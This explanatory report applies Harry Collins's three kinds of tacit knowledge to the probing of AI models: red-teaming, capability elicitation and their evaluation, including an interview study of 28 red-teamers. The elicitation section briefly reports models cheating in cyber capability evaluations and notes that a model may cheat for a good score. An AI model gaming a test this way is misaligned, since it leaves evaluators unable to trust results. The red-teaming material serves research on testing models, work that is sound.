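# Relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge in AI model probing

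## What is model-probing skill, and why does it matter whether it can be written down?

Model probing means interacting with an AI model to find out what it can do and how it fails. AI companies probe their models before releasing them, government institutes do it to estimate risks, and outside researchers do it to check the companies' claims. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer in text. With the right software, they can also browse the web or write and run programs. Their inner workings are hard to interpret, so people learn about them mostly by trying things. People who do this well rely on know-how that they have often not written down, and it is not obvious how much of it they could write down.

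Probing covers two activities, red-teaming and capability elicitation. Red-teaming means looking for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it fail or break its rules. The name comes from war games, in which a "red team" plays the enemy, and people in computer security borrowed it for testers who attack a company's defences with its permission. Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts (the text a person gives the model), tools and settings so that a test shows the most a model can do. The Georgetown University policy research centre CSET (2025) reported after a workshop on AI testing that people often use the two terms interchangeably.

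A homework helper for schoolchildren shows the difference between red-teaming and elicitation. Suppose its makers have told the model behind it to give hints and never the full answer. A red-teamer tries to get full answers out of it, and even one is a finding because it breaks the rule. Someone doing elicitation wants to know whether the same model could solve the hardest problem in the textbook. She drops the hints-only rule, gives the model a calculator, lets it work in steps and perhaps keeps the best of ten attempts. She treats a correct worked solution as a sign of ability.

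Negative results are hard to interpret. If a red-teamer gets no full answer, the rule may be solid or the red-teamer may have lacked imagination. If the model doesn't solve the hardest problem, it may be weak or the set-up may have been poor. CSET notes that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but never that none does. The value of a negative result therefore depends largely on the skill of the person who got it, and anyone who wants to rely on the result needs a way to judge that skill.

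The set-up can greatly affect a model's test results. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a July 2025 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the testing organisation METR found in 2024 that, on some tasks where a model acts through software over many steps, differences in elicitation changed the results far more than differences between model versions did. The paper concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't describe the elicitation behind it is a claim about only one testing configuration.

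### What a prober does

METR's (2024) guidelines describe the elicitation routine in some detail. Parts have become dated as models have changed, but the order of work is still a good introduction.

The prober starts by choosing a question narrow enough to test, such as whether a model can repair a broken program without help. She gathers relevant tasks and divides them into a practice set for trying out changes and a test set reserved for the final measurement. Then she writes the prompt, gives the model tools such as a command line, and builds or borrows "scaffolding", the software that passes the model its instructions, carries out the actions it selects and keeps track of long tasks.

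For red-teamers, choosing the question means writing a threat model, which describes the system, the people involved and what would count as harm. In a later survey of red-teaming tools, CSET compares this with a bank that hires people to test its vault. A bank worried about cat burglars gives the testers lockpicks and rope, while one worried about smooth talkers gives them personnel files. If the testers get the wrong materials, they may fail to get in, and the bank will overestimate its security.

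Next the prober runs the model and reads the transcripts, the records of what it wrote and did. She can learn little from a score of zero until she knows what caused it. Perhaps the scaffolding cut off the end of the instructions, or the model submitted its answer unchecked with plenty of its budget left. METR calls such failures spurious because they can be removed with a small repair and are unrelated to underlying ability. It calls a failure real when the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept and no obvious repair exists. There are also "tradeoffs", as when a model checks every step and runs out of budget. Telling it to hurry would improve its performance on this task but might hurt it on others.

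Evaluators need to read the transcripts behind good scores too. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes using AI tools on transcripts to find and fix cases of cheating in CAISI's own tests. Odd patterns in scores are another warning sign. METR suggests that if a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on repeated runs of one ten-point task, the task may be ambiguous, something may be crashing, or a lucky guess may earn a high score.

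After finding a likely cause, she changes something and tries again. Deciding when to stop is difficult. METR lets her stop once she has dealt with every spurious failure and has either addressed all the major types of failure or addressed the top five and found new ones still appearing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, leaves open how much effort is appropriate, because there will always be some way to improve the score. UK AISI has since released a tool that ends a test when its estimates are precise or stable enough. The tool helps her decide how many more runs to do, but it can't show whether she could have found a better prompt.

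The last steps are the test set and the report. METR asks for a written explanation of every test run that fell short of the best possible score, a list of warning signs, and a statement that the testers know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat the result.

All of this is written down, but two careful people could still apply phrases like "obvious fix", "major types of failure" and "good-faith best effort" differently to the same transcript, and their disagreement would change the result. METR's *autonomy evals guide* explains that testers who treat real failures as spurious will overestimate the model, while other sorting mistakes can make them underestimate it. METR hopes that a small team could do the work within a month once its members are "experienced at conducting these kinds of evaluations", though how they get that experience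 is a separate question. METR also acknowledged that its 2024 recommendations were "informed and reasoned guesses" and that it had not yet used them to carry out a full evaluation.

UK AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". Its checklist covers experimental design, prompts, scaffolding and fixing glaring failures. For the more intuitive and creative side, the institute relies on norms that its community of practitioners is still developing.

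### Knowing more than we can tell

Philosophers and sociologists call what the checklist leaves out tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that a person or group uses but has not put into words, or cannot. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can recognize a familiar face among a million others, usually without being able to say how.

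Thornton (2013) points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that Polanyi's remark sounds clear but isn't. It might mean that we cannot tell everything we know at any one moment, or that some of what we know could never be told. Polanyi conceded that it was hard to say exactly what he meant, and his example of the face does not show which reading is right.

A prober's knowledge could be tacit in at least three senses. First, she may always begin by checking whether the instructions reached the model whole, but never have mentioned it because nobody asked. She could pass this on in one sentence. Second, she may rely on many small judgements as she reads a long transcript. She can explain any one of them if asked, but each explanation takes others for granted, so she can never set them all out at once. Third, she may see that an answer is somehow wrong, much as one recognises a face, but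 be unable to state the rule she follows, if there is one, however much she is questioned.

These situations are very different for anyone hoping to write a manual. An interviewer could record the untold habit in an afternoon. Covering the many small judgement calls would take a long manual and sensible choices about what to leave out. If the last reading is right about some part of the skill, no manual can convey that part.

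### Why auditors need it in writing

Codification means documenting know-how so that someone who has never met the people who hold it can use it. Notes that only the writer's colleagues can understand are useful, but they do not count as codification in this sense.

A profession of auditors would struggle without a written account of its skill, though a single gifted tester can manage without one. The profession has to train more newcomers than its few experts can teach in person, and to examine them it has to state what a competent candidate should have done. Its members need to be able to repeat one another's work, including the steps the original team took without thinking. They also need to be able to show convincingly that a test was done badly, and "an experienced person would have noticed" is a weak argument if nobody can say what there was to notice.

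Participants in CSET's December 2024 workshop acknowledged that no best practices for red-teaming existed, and CSET thought it would be extremely valuable to be able to claim that one system "was red-teamed well in comparison to" another. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) says there is no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red-teaming, and reports a worry that some of it is more for show than for reducing risk.

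Legislators have begun to write laws as if the standards already existed. On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first US state to mandate independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires this of developers with annual revenues above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later, such a developer must hire a third-party auditor every year. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in the safety of these models.

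The audit concerns whether the company complies with the act's section on safety frameworks, and the text does not require the auditor to probe a model. But that section requires the company to publish and follow an account of how it assesses dangerous capabilities. To judge whether the company followed its account, the auditor will probably have to decide whether some test was good enough to count. The text also asks for both written standards and access to people who know the subject, so it does not rely on written standards alone.

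According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), from 2029 anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law must register and file a standard operating procedure that refers to recognised standards, although the state does not require developers to have an audit.

More written guidance is available than in 2024. In June 2026, UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* presented methods and practices the institute had developed while testing advanced systems. A month later, an international network of government testing bodies published a best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), which has a section on designing an evaluation protocol and running elicitation experiments. Testing bodies are clearly writing down some of what they know, but it is uncertain how much of the skill can be written down.

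### One word, several obstacles

The answer depends on why a piece of know-how is unwritten. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes relational tacit knowledge, which people could write down but haven't, from somatic tacit knowledge, which sits in trained bodies and brains, and collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a community. If he is right, each kind is a different obstacle with its own remedy: getting people to write, giving the learner practice, or bringing the learner into the community.

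These do not correspond neatly to the three readings of Polanyi. Knowledge may be impossible to put into words because it lies in one person's trained eye, or because it depends on a community's changing sense of what counts as a serious failure. Practising alone would help only in the first case. A profession that misjudges which kind of knowledge it is dealing with could spend years refining a manual for something only practice can teach, or make trainees spend a year beside an expert to learn what she might have told them in a memo.

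No published work seems to have applied Collins's categories to the people who probe AI models. The closest uses concern AI systems. *Hivemind* (2026), on AI assistants that pass on what an organisation's employees know, says that AI memory can begin to approximate relational knowledge but not somatic or collective knowledge. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reviews a dispute over whether machines can have tacit knowledge at all. On one side, Collins and his co-author Thorne argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using judgements formed in conversation within small expert groups, and that language models cannot currently reach those judgements.

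This report's application of the categories to probers is therefore a new argument with no published finding behind it. Its value depends on whether the categories fit each piece of a prober's actual know-how and help a trainer or examiner decide what to do about it.

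## How do relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge differ?

In 1971 Collins wrote a master's dissertation on how physicists learned to build a new type of laser, and he compared the process to learning a language rather than gathering separate bits of information. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he recalls that he had never heard of Polanyi until a journal referee told him that he was writing about tacit knowledge. In 2001 he divided tacit knowledge into five kinds, and in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* he settled on three. He expected the first draft to take four weeks, but the book took two years, partly because he couldn't explain tacit knowledge without first explaining explicit knowledge, which nobody had tried to do, as far as he could find.

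### What counts as explicit

Collins begins with physical objects that he calls strings. A string is anything with a pattern that someone could use as information, such as ink on a page, sound waves in the air or marks the sea leaves on a beach. He wanted a word so general that it meant almost nothing, and he says "thing" might have been a better choice.

Strings have no meaning until someone interprets them, which takes prior knowledge. Someone who has made bread can follow a recipe that says to knead the dough until it is smooth, but someone who has never touched dough doesn't know when to stop. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes Collins as defining explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can transfer with strings, to some extent, "in the right circumstances". The same instructions may therefore make a skill explicit for one reader and leave it tacit for another.

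Collins is less sure why people find it easier to read a string one way than another. A regular driver has no doubt what a stop sign means, though nothing in the red paint forces anyone to brake. Collins says the sign "affords" an interpretation, but admits he uses the word as a "conceptual bandage".

He lists four ways to make something explicit. Elaboration means using a longer string where a short one fails. For example, a novice who can't do anything with "check the transcript" may manage with two pages on what to look for. Transformation means changing a string's physical form so that it works better, such as by enlarging small print or typing up a mumbled recording. Mechanization means building a machine that does the task. Explanation means giving a scientific account of why something happens, such as why a bicycle stays upright.

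Mechanization looks out of place on Collins's list, because a machine can do a job without anyone learning how to do it. Charles Lowney, a reviewer of the book, pointed out that building a machine is just another way of turning one string into another. Collins liked the remark but replied that nobody would build a machine without being able to use and interpret it, which is why he counts it. He also says he put the list together "with a lot of sweat and a pick and shovel" and would be happier with a theory that made it obvious why there are four items rather than three or five.

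Collins ranks the kinds of tacit knowledge by how hard they are to make explicit. Relational tacit knowledge is the easiest, somatic tacit knowledge is harder and collective tacit knowledge is the hardest. He thinks people could in principle make both relational and somatic knowledge explicit, although with somatic knowledge the result may be a machine or a scientific explanation that is useless to a learner. He can't foresee a way to make collective knowledge explicit.

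### Relational tacit knowledge

The standard example of relational tacit knowledge concerns the length of a wire in the TEA laser, which Collins studied. A TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser sends very short electrical pulses across a gas at ordinary air pressure. One of its connecting wires, the top lead, had to be short because a longer wire has more inductance, so it opposes sudden changes in current more strongly. Some early builders didn't know that the length mattered, but their lasers worked because they copied working designs that happened to have short top leads.

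A circuit diagram normally shows that two parts are connected but not how long the wire between them should be, so someone working only from the diagram could easily get the length wrong. But the missing knowledge is simple enough that physicists could pass it on in one sentence once they understood the effect of the wire's length.

Collins gives several reasons why knowledge like this stays unwritten:

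- Concealed knowledge is knowledge that people keep to themselves on purpose.
- Ostensive knowledge is what someone can learn by looking, pointing or feeling, when a description in words would be hopelessly complicated.
- Logistically demanding knowledge would take more effort to write down than anyone is willing to spend. A shopkeeper who remembers where ten thousand spare parts are could make a list, but she has a shop to run.
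- Mismatched saliences occur when an expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear, and the learner doesn't know what to ask.
- Unrecognised knowledge is something a person does without realising that it matters. A visitor may pick up the habit without either of them noticing.

One fact can move between these groups. The short top lead was unrecognised knowledge while people copied it without understanding it. If a builder later understood it but forgot to mention it to a visitor, that would be mismatched saliences. If she kept quiet to stay ahead of a rival, it would be concealed knowledge. The remedy also changes, since reminding people to mention things won't help if they are keeping secrets.

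Collins says that people can make relational knowledge explicit "at least a bit at a time". A laboratory writing a manual could therefore include any particular trick, but not all of them at once, and it will always have some that nobody has thought to mention.

### Somatic tacit knowledge

Riding a bicycle is the usual example of somatic tacit knowledge. Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright, which Collins discusses. When the bicycle tilts by an angle α, the rider has to steer into a curve on the side of the tilt. The radius r of the curve should be proportional to the square of her speed v divided by the tilt:

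r ∝ v² / α

She needs a curve with four times the radius if she doubles her speed at the same tilt, and half the radius if the tilt doubles at the same speed.

Nobody learns to ride by applying Polanyi's formula, because the rider would fall before finishing the calculation. A robot with much faster reactions might manage it, though, and Collins concludes that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". On his list, the formula is an explanation and the robot would be a mechanization.

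The obstacle is the human body and brain. Collins uses the example of cycling on the Moon to argue that human experience depends on the bodies people happen to have. A bicycle topples more slowly in weak gravity, so a rider there would have a little more time to think. Collins also notes that skilled typists slow down when they pay attention to the keys. He attributes this to people rather than to typing itself, since a machine that scanned a printed page and retyped it would not have this problem.

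For a teacher, though, facts about people matter most. An engineer may program a robot to ride a bicycle, but a child still has to learn by practicing.

### Collective tacit knowledge

People acquire collective tacit knowledge by taking part in a community's life. According to a review by Taber, Collins sees individuals as parasites that feed on knowledge located in society.

Language is Collins's main example of collective tacit knowledge. His argument comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and is about rules. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will probably say 10, 12, 14, 16. But the rule "go on in the same way" doesn't determine that answer, since there are many ways of going on. Even "add 2" doesn't, because a perverse pupil could add the digit 2 to the end and write 82, 822, 8222. The teacher could forbid this with another rule, but the pupil could misread that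 one too. And in a crowd of cheering children, the correct way to continue is "who do we appreciate?" Collins concludes that people know how to go on because they share a form of life, and that no set of rules contains all the rules for applying it.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) gives a similar example from algebra. A pupil has to know that x means the same in chalk as in ballpoint pen, and the same on Tuesday as on Monday, but that a capital X sometimes means something different. If the teacher kept adding to this list, it would come to resemble a record of every past use of x, and the pupil still couldn't work out from it how to use x next time. Collins adds that a person might sensibly say that Mr Jones taught her to solve equations in the third week of January 1947, but not that he taught her to use symbols that week.

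His other case is a master baker. He thinks a machine can take over much of a baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Perhaps this is because customers in one town can send back a loaf with a burnt crust that customers in another pay extra for, and both may change their minds. An engineer can build a machine to match whatever standard she gives it, but she has to get that standard from people who buy and eat bread, and keep going back to them.

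Collins claims only that people can't foresee making collective knowledge explicit by small steps from what they know now. He allows that some genius might explain social life scientifically tomorrow. He compares his position with Newton's on gravity, which nobody could see or touch but which had obvious effects. The comparison is a fair defence of using the idea, but it also shows that he relies on "the social" to explain things without having an explanation of it. Stephen Turner, in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, thinks that a social account of understanding can do without the collective part.

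### Why the three feel alike

A beginner can't tell which kind of knowledge she is missing. If she can't get the laser to work, someone may be hiding a trick, her hands may be clumsy, or she may not yet know what people in the field regard as working. In each case she has to spend time with people who know how to do it, and learning feels like slowly getting better at it. Collins thinks this is probably why nobody had distinguished the three kinds before, along with their mostly occurring together. He says he managed it only after separating out the relational kind, and that all his earlier writing had mixed the three.

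The scheme is also easy to misapply. Lowney gave learning a master craftsman's skill as an example of relational tacit knowledge, and he used the fighting arts to question Collins's account of somatic tacit knowledge. Collins objected that no craft belongs to only one kind. A fighter needs trained reflexes, but he also needs to know what counts as a proper way to win, which rules out smashing his opponent's head with a baseball bat.

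Cycling also involves all three kinds of tacit knowledge, although it is the standard example of somatic knowledge. It therefore makes no sense to ask which kind it is. Suppose a woman borrows a friend's bicycle. She balances by somatic knowledge. The friend knows that the back brake sticks but forgot to mention it, and that knowledge is relational. At a busy junction, the woman uses collective knowledge of how people behave on that city's roads to judge whether a driver's wave means "go ahead" or "get out of the way".

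It makes little sense to classify model probing as a single kind of tacit knowledge. Each component of the skill has to be classified separately, and two components that a trainee learns in the same week from the same colleague may be of different kinds.

### The laser and the sapphire

Collins's two best-known laboratory studies show how difficult this sorting is with real skills. In his 1974 paper, he followed the TEA laser from North America to Britain. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated the device in 1968 and kept it secret until early 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, by asking at each who else was doing it. He also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications and searched for papers citing the original work, and found no others. He interviewed people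 at these laboratories, and later at five in North America that had been involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

The laser suited the purpose because it either worked or it didn't, which made success easy to recognise. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or people moving between laboratories. A middleman who had never built a laser could not pass on the skill. Collins heard of two cases in which people failed after learning from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one.

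Some of this was secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always included enough to prove the work had succeeded, but never enough for a reader to repeat it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. One said he had told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

In other cases, the people who knew how to build the laser didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on a set of equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British laboratory tried to follow the equations but couldn't overcome the difficulties, and Collins estimates that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000 as a result. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had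 built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

The study supports only a limited conclusion, because it covers a handful of laboratories working on one device while it was still new, and their early articles were mainly claims to have built it first. The laboratories' failure to build the laser from those articles doesn't prove that a better article wouldn't have been enough. Collins says he can't rule out a laboratory succeeding from published sources. He mentions a later article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, which one American laboratory had begun to follow. The laboratory's staff first telephoned the authors to check that the measurements were right.

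*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) examines a measurement skill. The quality factor of a material, or Q, indicates how long it rings after someone strikes it. It is defined as 2π times the energy stored in the vibration divided by the energy lost in each cycle. Physicists wanted mirrors with a very high Q for detecting gravitational waves, because a purer tone would interfere less with the signal. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. Physicists in the United States, Australia and Britain tried to repeat the result, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷.

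To measure Q, the physicists hung a small sapphire cylinder from a loop of thread or wire in a vacuum chamber, made it vibrate and timed how quickly the vibration died away. These crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that rate, a Q of 4 × 10⁸ means the vibration takes about 37 minutes to shrink to half its size. If energy leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, the vibration dies away sooner and the measured Q is lower than the sapphire's true Q.

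Members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, worked in Glasgow for a week. They didn't measure a high Q on either visit. The Glasgow group then spent three weeks on a piece of sapphire that Checkhov had left behind, trying 20 suspensions, but the highest Q they measured was 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that the piece wasn't as good as he had said. They still trusted him because they had seen how carefully he worked. In June 1999 he came back with another piece, and after a further week they measured a Q above 10⁸. One of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

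Collins watched some of this work and interviewed the Glasgow group about what they had learned. Checkhov used a much shorter thread than they did, which reduced the risk of the thread vibrating along with the crystal. He pumped out less air for trial runs, which halved the pumping time and let him do more runs. He used fine Chinese silk, which he greased with lard or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Only some of the Glasgow physicists turned out to have suitable skin, and they recorded a switch from "George-grease" back to "Fred-grease" in their notebook.

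Some of this was already in print. The Moscow group had written in a book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. The book also had a drawing of a very short suspension, though Collins notes that a reader could easily have taken it for a schematic sketch. The Glasgow group needed to see Checkhov at work to learn which details to take seriously and how much care they needed.

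In 2001 Collins sorted these lessons into a list that resembled his later sub-types of relational knowledge. The list did not yet have categories for logistically demanding or somatic knowledge, and it included abilities such as speaking one's native language. He put the length of the thread under concealed knowledge or mismatched saliences, which seems right, since anyone could have written it down. The grease is harder to classify. One Glasgow physicist looked at the band of grease on the crystal and judged that there wasn't quite enough, saying that he had a "feel" for it from experience. Collins called this ostensive knowledge, but under the 2010 scheme one could argue that it was partly somatic, because looking at a single good example might not have been enough to train the physicist's eye.

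The bad piece of sapphire caused some of the delay, so missing skill doesn't explain all of it. Personal contact helped Glasgow, but it may not have been the only way to succeed. Collins mentions that an Australian group reported repeating the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire.

The sapphire case is a closer precedent for model probing than the laser. A laser builder can see that she has failed, but a physicist who measures a low Q doesn't know whether the sapphire or her technique is poor. Similarly, a prober who gets a low test score doesn't know whether the model or the probing is at fault. The leader of the Glasgow group said that in the past, if several runs in a morning gave the same value, they would have been tempted to accept it, whereas Checkhov would go on for days, changing tiny details. The runs agreed because they all had the same flaw, and a prober who accepts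 a repeated low score could be making the same mistake. The comparison doesn't hold for high results. Collins says that a falsely high Q is unlikely unless someone cheats, but a model may itself cheat to get a good score.

He suggested a modest improvement to scientific papers, in which authors would report how long a result took them the first time and how hard it still is. In his invented example, a team needed 17 months and about 165 runs at first, and now usually needs about 7 runs on a new sample. These figures wouldn't teach anyone how to grease a thread, but they would help a reader who had failed ten times decide whether to keep going.

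### Does Collins classify knowledge or tasks?

In 2013 the journal *Philosophia Scientiæ* devoted an issue to Collins's scheme, and some of the contributors doubted its foundations. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton objects that Collins set out to classify what people know but ended up classifying what they do. A skilled typist, a beginner and a robot can all type the same page with different knowledge. The typist knows where the keys are without thinking about them, the beginner has to look for each letter, and the robot knows nothing.

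Thornton finds the same problem in the bicycle example. If an engineer programs a robot to ride by Polanyi's formula, then on Collins's account cycling becomes less tacit for everyone, including people who have never heard of the robot, even though the way they ride has not changed. Thornton calls this "action at a distance" and attributes it to Collins's broad concept of a string. Almost anything counts as a string, so almost any causal process counts as making something explicit, and it is hard to see what remains tacit.

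Thornton also doubts that the early builders knew in any sense that the top lead should be short. They plainly had no explicit knowledge of this and had copied a design that happened to work.

Collins had given a partial answer before Thornton's paper appeared. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* he says he is interested in what groups know and how they pass it on, not in anyone's personal experience of it. He would also start from the idea that knowing something is knowing how to do something. By that standard, a physicist who can build a working laser knows how to build one, regardless of what she can say about the wire.

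This reply doesn't quite work for the top lead. Suppose she had to rearrange the parts to fit a smaller room. If she would still keep the lead short, she has a skill, even if she can't explain it. If she would double its length, she has only made a good copy of someone else's laser. Collins's definition needs a test like this because someone can succeed by luck or imitation and then fail when the conditions change.

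Collins also concedes part of the general point. He wants to treat knowledge as "stuff" that exists apart from human experience, yet he holds that only humans know things, and he says there is "something not quite squared-away there". He returns to the discussion in *Refining the Tacit*, his contribution to the 2013 issue, and describes himself there as an amateur in philosophy who has taken the later Wittgenstein as his model.

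Thornton is right that these are separate questions, and the distinction matters to anyone who trains or examines people. An examiner wants to know what a candidate can do and explain. The author of a manual wants to know whether a reader could learn the task from the page. Building a robot that can ride a bicycle doesn't answer either question. But Thornton's objection doesn't remove Collins's three obstacles. People still leave things unsaid, need practice and depend on a community's standards, whether or not one calls the results three kinds of knowledge.

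Soler and Zwart (2013), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, accept more of the scheme and try to repair it. They question both the definition and the name of the relational kind, propose another name, and argue that it differs from the other two more seriously than they differ from each other. The difficulty is visible in Collins's own list, whose items are unwritten for different reasons. A secret depends on the relationship between two people, but the shopkeeper's memory for spare parts stays unwritten because writing it down is a chore. The items are alike in that someone could write them down. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks this kind is more interesting than Collins allows, because it exposes how unclear the line between tacit and explicit can be.

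Soler and Zwart also recommend that anyone who calls knowledge tacit or explicit should say for whom and when, and, if they call it explicit, which of the four senses they mean. Collins doesn't object to specifying when, since he sees no puzzle in knowledge being tacit at one moment and explicit at another. The advice would prevent a good deal of confusion, because people could otherwise argue about a claim without disagreeing. For example, "Balancing a bicycle is explicit" is true for an engineer with a formula and false for a six-year-old.

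Their most awkward question for Collins is about tacit knowledge that is both individual and intellectual, which doesn't seem to fit his categories. A prober who has worked alone for years might have developed her own good way of guessing why a model failed, without ever putting it into words. If she could explain it when asked, her knowledge is relational, even though nobody else is involved. If she couldn't, Collins would presumably have to call it somatic, because it sits in her trained brain. That would put a way of reasoning in the same category as keeping one's balance.

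## Which probing know-how is unwritten but could be written?

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't. Stephen Henry, a doctor who reviewed Collins's book for the journal of the Polanyi Society in 2011, gives an example from medicine. A doctor who is running late looks at a patient's rash and doesn't notice that she is annoyed about the wait. He would have noticed if he had paid more attention, and she could easily have told him, but the subject didn't come up.

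Probers probably have a lot of unwritten knowledge that could be written down, and Collins's five groups help to sort it. The examples below are invented and harmless.

### Five things a prober might leave out

Secrecy is the easiest reason to recognise. Suppose a testing company has written 200 arithmetic puzzles for comparing models. It keeps them private because models learn from public text, and a model trained on the answers would score well without being any better at arithmetic. The puzzles are already in the company's files, so they are explicit for its staff and tacit for everyone else. An outsider needs permission to see them rather than better writing, and an auditor with permission could read the whole set in a morning. But the company has a good reason to keep the puzzles secret for as long as it uses the test.

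A transcript may show something that an expert can point to but can't easily describe. Collins calls such knowledge ostensive. For example, a model planning a week of school dinners within a budget might keep rearranging the menus and announcing improvements without ever checking the cost. An experienced prober sees that it isn't making progress. If she wrote "watch for activity without progress", a beginner might apply the phrase to a model that was revising its work sensibly. She would do better to show him two annotated transcripts, one of useful revision and one of the unproductive kind.

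Probers have an advantage over the sapphire physicists because a transcript is text, so a reader can see exactly what the expert saw. A drawing of a greased thread leaves out most of what matters. The main obstacles are practical, since a transcript may run to hundreds of pages or contain private information. A few examples may not be enough to teach a beginner what to notice, in which case part of the skill isn't relational.

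Some knowledge stays unwritten because writing it down would take too long. A prober who has worked with thirty models may remember that one tends to overlook the last item in a long list, another does better with dates written out in full, and a third loses track of its position in tables with too many columns. Putting all this in a reference table might take her two weeks, and by then newer versions of some models would be out. Software that automatically saves every setting and reply would save her some time, but she would still have to write down why she chose the settings.

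Mismatched saliences are harder to deal with because nobody notices the omission. Many tools for running models let the tester set a maximum length for each answer. An experienced prober raises this limit before giving a model a long problem, since an answer that stops halfway will usually fail. She has done this for so many years that it doesn't occur to her to mention it in her instructions for a new colleague. He has never heard of the limit, so he can't ask about it. He leaves it unchanged, gets a low score and reports that the model is weak.

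The expert could ask someone from outside the team to follow her instructions while she watched, and add a sentence wherever he went wrong. This would take her an afternoon and would probably improve the instructions more than another month of writing alone. Telling her to write down everything wouldn't solve the problem, because she would have to include steps as obvious as plugging in the computer.

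Unrecognised knowledge is different because experts can't describe it even when asked. Suppose a team tests how well models answer questions about long documents. The team's founder happened to paste in the document first and type the question underneath, and everyone since has used her template. If the models do better with the question at the end, this team will get higher scores than a rival that puts the question first, and neither will know why. The team can't write down the explanation until someone runs an experiment that changes only the order.

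The team could still pass on the benefit by publishing its exact template. Readers would copy the order of the parts without understanding it, as the early laser builders copied short leads. Readers who rearranged the template for a new task would lose the benefit.

### What 28 red-teamers had written down

Real evidence from the field's early days is messier than these examples. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports on interviews with 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when formal red teams for language models barely existed. The researchers started with the people who were most active in online discussions and asked each of them to suggest others. The group included research scientists, an artist, a game designer and someone who did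 inventory at a weed farm.

The interviews took place by video call and lasted 1,603 minutes in total, a little under an hour each on average. To uncover tacit knowledge, the researchers asked participants to share their screens and demonstrate an attempt on a live model while explaining what they were doing, a method psychologists call thinking aloud. They added this after the first interview, when they realised that a concrete example would make the conversation much more productive. It is a sensible way to find mismatched saliences, because a person may mention a step while working that she would leave out of a summary.

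The researchers used grounded theory, which meant labelling passages in their data, grouping the labels and building an explanation from the groups, instead of starting with a theory to test. Two of them labelled the first three interviews together and then invited one of the interviewees to join them, because they thought his knowledge would help. The team attached 265 different labels to more than 2,000 passages. As an insider, the interviewee could explain things the others would have missed, but he may also have taken for granted some of the same things as the people he was studying.

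The researchers compiled a catalogue of 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the interviews. In the catalogue, a technique is something concrete to try on a model, and a strategy is a more general approach that includes an idea of when and why to use it. The names of the techniques came mainly from the participants, but the researchers had to name the strategies themselves. This suggests that the red-teamers had ready words for what they typed but far fewer for the thinking behind it. Still, in interviews of about an hour each, they told the researchers enough to describe both.

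The catalogue is good evidence that much of this know-how was relational, since people put it into words once somebody asked. But a reader who learned from it what red-teamers had tried might still have little idea what to try next. The researchers didn't measure how often each technique worked, don't claim that the list is exhaustive, and say that the craft also depends on experience and intuition.

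Most participants (more than 14 of the 28) had no structured way of tracking their prompts or the models' replies, and many thought they should have one. One participant described his notes and documents as "kind of a jumbled mess", and another split his between a phone app and discussion threads on a programming site. Someone else kept a spreadsheet comparing the strengths and weaknesses of different models, and thought he might eventually cover a hundred.

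People shared material across Twitter, Reddit and various Discord and Slack groups, often as screenshots. One Slack group was invitation-only, for professional red-teamers from any employer. A few people collected examples in blog posts and repositories, which others then relied on. The community had no public standards for organising this material and no agreed name for what it was doing. Six participants called it prompt engineering and four called it red-teaming, while others preferred terms such as alchemy or scrying. A newcomer would have had trouble searching for advice without knowing which term its author had used.

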